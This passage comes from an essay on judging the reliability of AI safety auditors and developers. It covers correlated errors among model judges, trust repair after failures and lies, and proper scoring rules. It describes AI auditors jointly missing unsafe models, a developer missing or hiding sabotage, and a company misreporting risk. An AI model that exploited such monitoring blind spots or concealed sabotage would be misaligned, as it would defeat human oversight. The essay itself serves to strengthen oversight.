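In their example, one source is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, but if the worse source also makes every error the better one makes, both are wrong 5 per cent of the time. The next table applies the formula to the two auditors, assuming that their false alarms are as correlated as their misses.

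| Correlation (r) | Unsafe models that both miss | Chance of being unsafe after two clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.81% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 0.90% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 1.00% |
| 0.56 | 49% | 1.07% |
| 1 | 60% | 1.27% |

The second clean report brings the chance below 1 per cent only if the correlation is below about 0.4. The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested how well leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose the better of two responses. Each model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as if their errors had been independent.

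Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when they agreed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

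Choosing auditors from different developers may help a little. *SynthAVE* reports an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among models from the same developer. But Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing different families lowered the correlation only from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method, and hardly changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. For the two auditors here, that reduction would lower the remaining risk from 0.98 to 0.93 per cent. Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models they tested shared errors about as much across companies as within them.

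Mixing strong models with weak ones makes their errors more independent, but it can make the verdict worse. In Hossain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of three leading models was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for a mixed panel of eleven. This trade-off may worsen, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

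All these studies gave every model the same material to judge. Auditors each hold their own conversations with a target, so chance differences between conversations may make their misses overlap less. The official can measure the overlap by planting 100 flaws and counting how many both auditors miss. If each auditor misses 60 and their misses are independent, about 36 flaws will be missed by both. If both miss the same 50, the correlation is about 0.58, and the official should look for a second source that works differently, such as a person who reads the code the model wrote.

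Some shared errors show up without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims in a pair, they must share an error, since one of the claims is false. The check can't find cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so finding no shared errors this way doesn't show that the models' errors are independent.

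The threshold also helps the official decide how much to pay for a second audit. With only one clean report, the official blocks the model and gains nothing. With an independent second audit, the official can release most of these models. The average gain is 0.18 times B per model audited, which is the most the audit is worth. If the correlation is above 0.4, the audit is worth nothing for this decision, because the official would block the model whatever the result.

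### Restoring trust with further successes

After a failure, a source can regain trust by being right again, but this is slow when failures are rare. It takes about 14 successes to offset one failure on the routine claims described earlier, and about 91 for the developers whose claims prove false 0.5 or 2 per cent of the time.

People may forgive a source's failures sooner than they should. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths and asked how probable each signal made one of two answers. People overreacted to signals that favoured one answer by less than about 1.8 to 1 and underreacted to stronger ones. Under the model that best fits these results, people would treat a failure that is 20 to 1 evidence against a source as about 7.6 to 1, and a success that is 1.24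 to 1 evidence in its favour as about 1.31 to 1. Seven or eight successes would then seem to make up for the failure, when it takes 14. The guessing task was very abstract, though, and Augenblick and colleagues also found that people give too little weight to the number of signals, which would slow forgiveness down.

Lies do more lasting damage than selfish behaviour alone. In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 people played a game in which they could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money, and the partner decided how much to return. The scripted partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Half the players also received false promises of $12 before the first two rounds.

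Players who had not received the false promises came to trust the partner again. Among players who received no later apology or promise, being lied to lowered their estimated long-run chance of passing the money by 37 percentage points. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception, but seven rounds are too few to show that.

They also tested a promise to behave better. If the partner hadn't lied before, the promise made players 58 points more likely to pass the money in the next round, but the effect fell to 7 points three rounds later and did not last. If the partner had lied, the promise had very little effect even at first. An official should be at least as sceptical of such a promise from a company. A source can also lose more trust by breaking a promise to improve than by staying silent. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes research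 in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

### Repairing or replacing the source

A developer can recover trust much faster by finding the cause of a failure, fixing it and letting someone else test the repair. Suppose a developer missed a case of sabotage because its tests used only short tasks, and it then adds longer ones. The new tests will find 90 per cent of such flaws if the repair works and 40 per cent if it doesn't. An outsider plants five such flaws that the developer hasn't seen, and the tests find all five. That result is about 58 times as likely if the repair works as if it doesn't, so an official who gave the repair an even chance of working should now be 98 per cent sure that it does.

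This restores trust in the developer's ability to find that kind of flaw, but not in its honesty. A developer that had hidden the sabotage would have to give outsiders direct access to its test logs so that the official didn't have to take its word.

A repair can also break something else. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider what an old system's record shows about a new one that is probably no worse. If the old system fails once in 1,000 tasks and an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse, the most cautious estimate of the new failure rate is about 10 per cent. The estimate is this high because the assessor's beliefs set no limit on how often the new system might fail if it is worse. Tests of the new system that find no failures can lower this estimate.

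They also warn against a method that looks cautious but gives too optimistic an answer. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start from their beliefs about the old system and update them with the new system's clean tests. If the old system was terrible, the new one may be merely mediocre, and a mediocre system is more likely than a terrible one to pass the tests.

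Replacing a source discards its record of successes as well as failures. With the earlier prior of eight successes and two failures, an auditor that has been right 40 times and wrong 5 times has an estimated success rate of 87 per cent. An untried replacement from the same group starts at 80 per cent, so dismissing the old auditor after its fifth failure would make the next verdict less reliable. If the old auditor had been right 15 times and wrong 10 times, its estimate would be 66 per cent and the replacement would be the better choice. Similarly, if a developer is right that its new model is too different for the old model's failures to matter, the old model's successes don't matter either.

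### Scoring that rewards honesty

Sources change what they say when they know how officials will score them. If an official counts only failures, a source can look perfect by saying nothing or by making claims too vague to be proven wrong. Companies also have less reason to report their own failures.

A proper scoring rule is one under which a source gets its best expected score by stating the probability it really believes. The Brier score has this property. Suppose a source believes that an event has probability t but states probability s. Its expected score is

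t(1 − s)² + (1 − t)s² = t(1 − t) + (s − t)²

The source can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when s equals t. For example, a researcher who thinks a safeguard has a 70 per cent chance of holding expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70 per cent, 0.25 for saying 90 per cent and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Lower scores are better, so the researcher does best by reporting honestly. If the official didn't square the gap between forecast and outcome, the expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70 per cent and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the researcher would do best by exaggerating.

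The official can stop sources from staying silent by giving them all the same questions and filling any blank with the base rate. A source that knows more than the base rate then expects to score better by answering.

Small changes to the rules can stop a proper score from rewarding honest forecasts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explains that giving prizes only to the highest-ranked forecasters encourages participants to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the Brier score is no longer proper when it is multiplied by the fraction of the time a forecaster took part, as it is on several platforms.

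A proper score encourages honesty only if the source cares enough about its score. Suppose a company believes that its model has a 2 per cent chance of being unsafe, but can get it released by reporting 0.9 per cent. The lie worsens its expected Brier score by (0.02 − 0.009)², or 0.000121. If the official charged the company a fine proportional to its score, the maximum fine would have to be over 8,000 times what the release is worth to the company to make lying unprofitable. The official should therefore get the probability from someone who doesn't profit from the release.

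### A checklist for vetting a source

1. **Write the claim so that it can fail, with a deadline.** People tend to count vague claims as successes, which leads to too much trust.
2. **Find out how many claims the source made and who chose the ones on show.** A source's own selection leads to too much trust, and a critic's leads to too little.
3. **Start from the base rate.** Ignoring it leads to too much trust where reliable sources are rare and too little where they are common.
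4. **Weigh each result by how often reliable and unreliable sources would produce it.** People usually give too much credit for routine successes and too little for bold ones.
5. **Decide whether each failure shows a lack of skill or of honesty.** People tend to infer incompetence from dishonesty, which leads to too little trust in a dishonest source's skill.
6. **Discount results and sources that share a cause of error.** Counting them as independent makes the official too confident, and usually too trusting when several AI auditors all give clean reports.
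7. **Compare the chance that the claim is false with B/(B + L).** Officials who have already given failures extra weight for the damage they did will rely on the source too little, and those who use the same threshold for every decision will rely on it too much when the stakes are highest.
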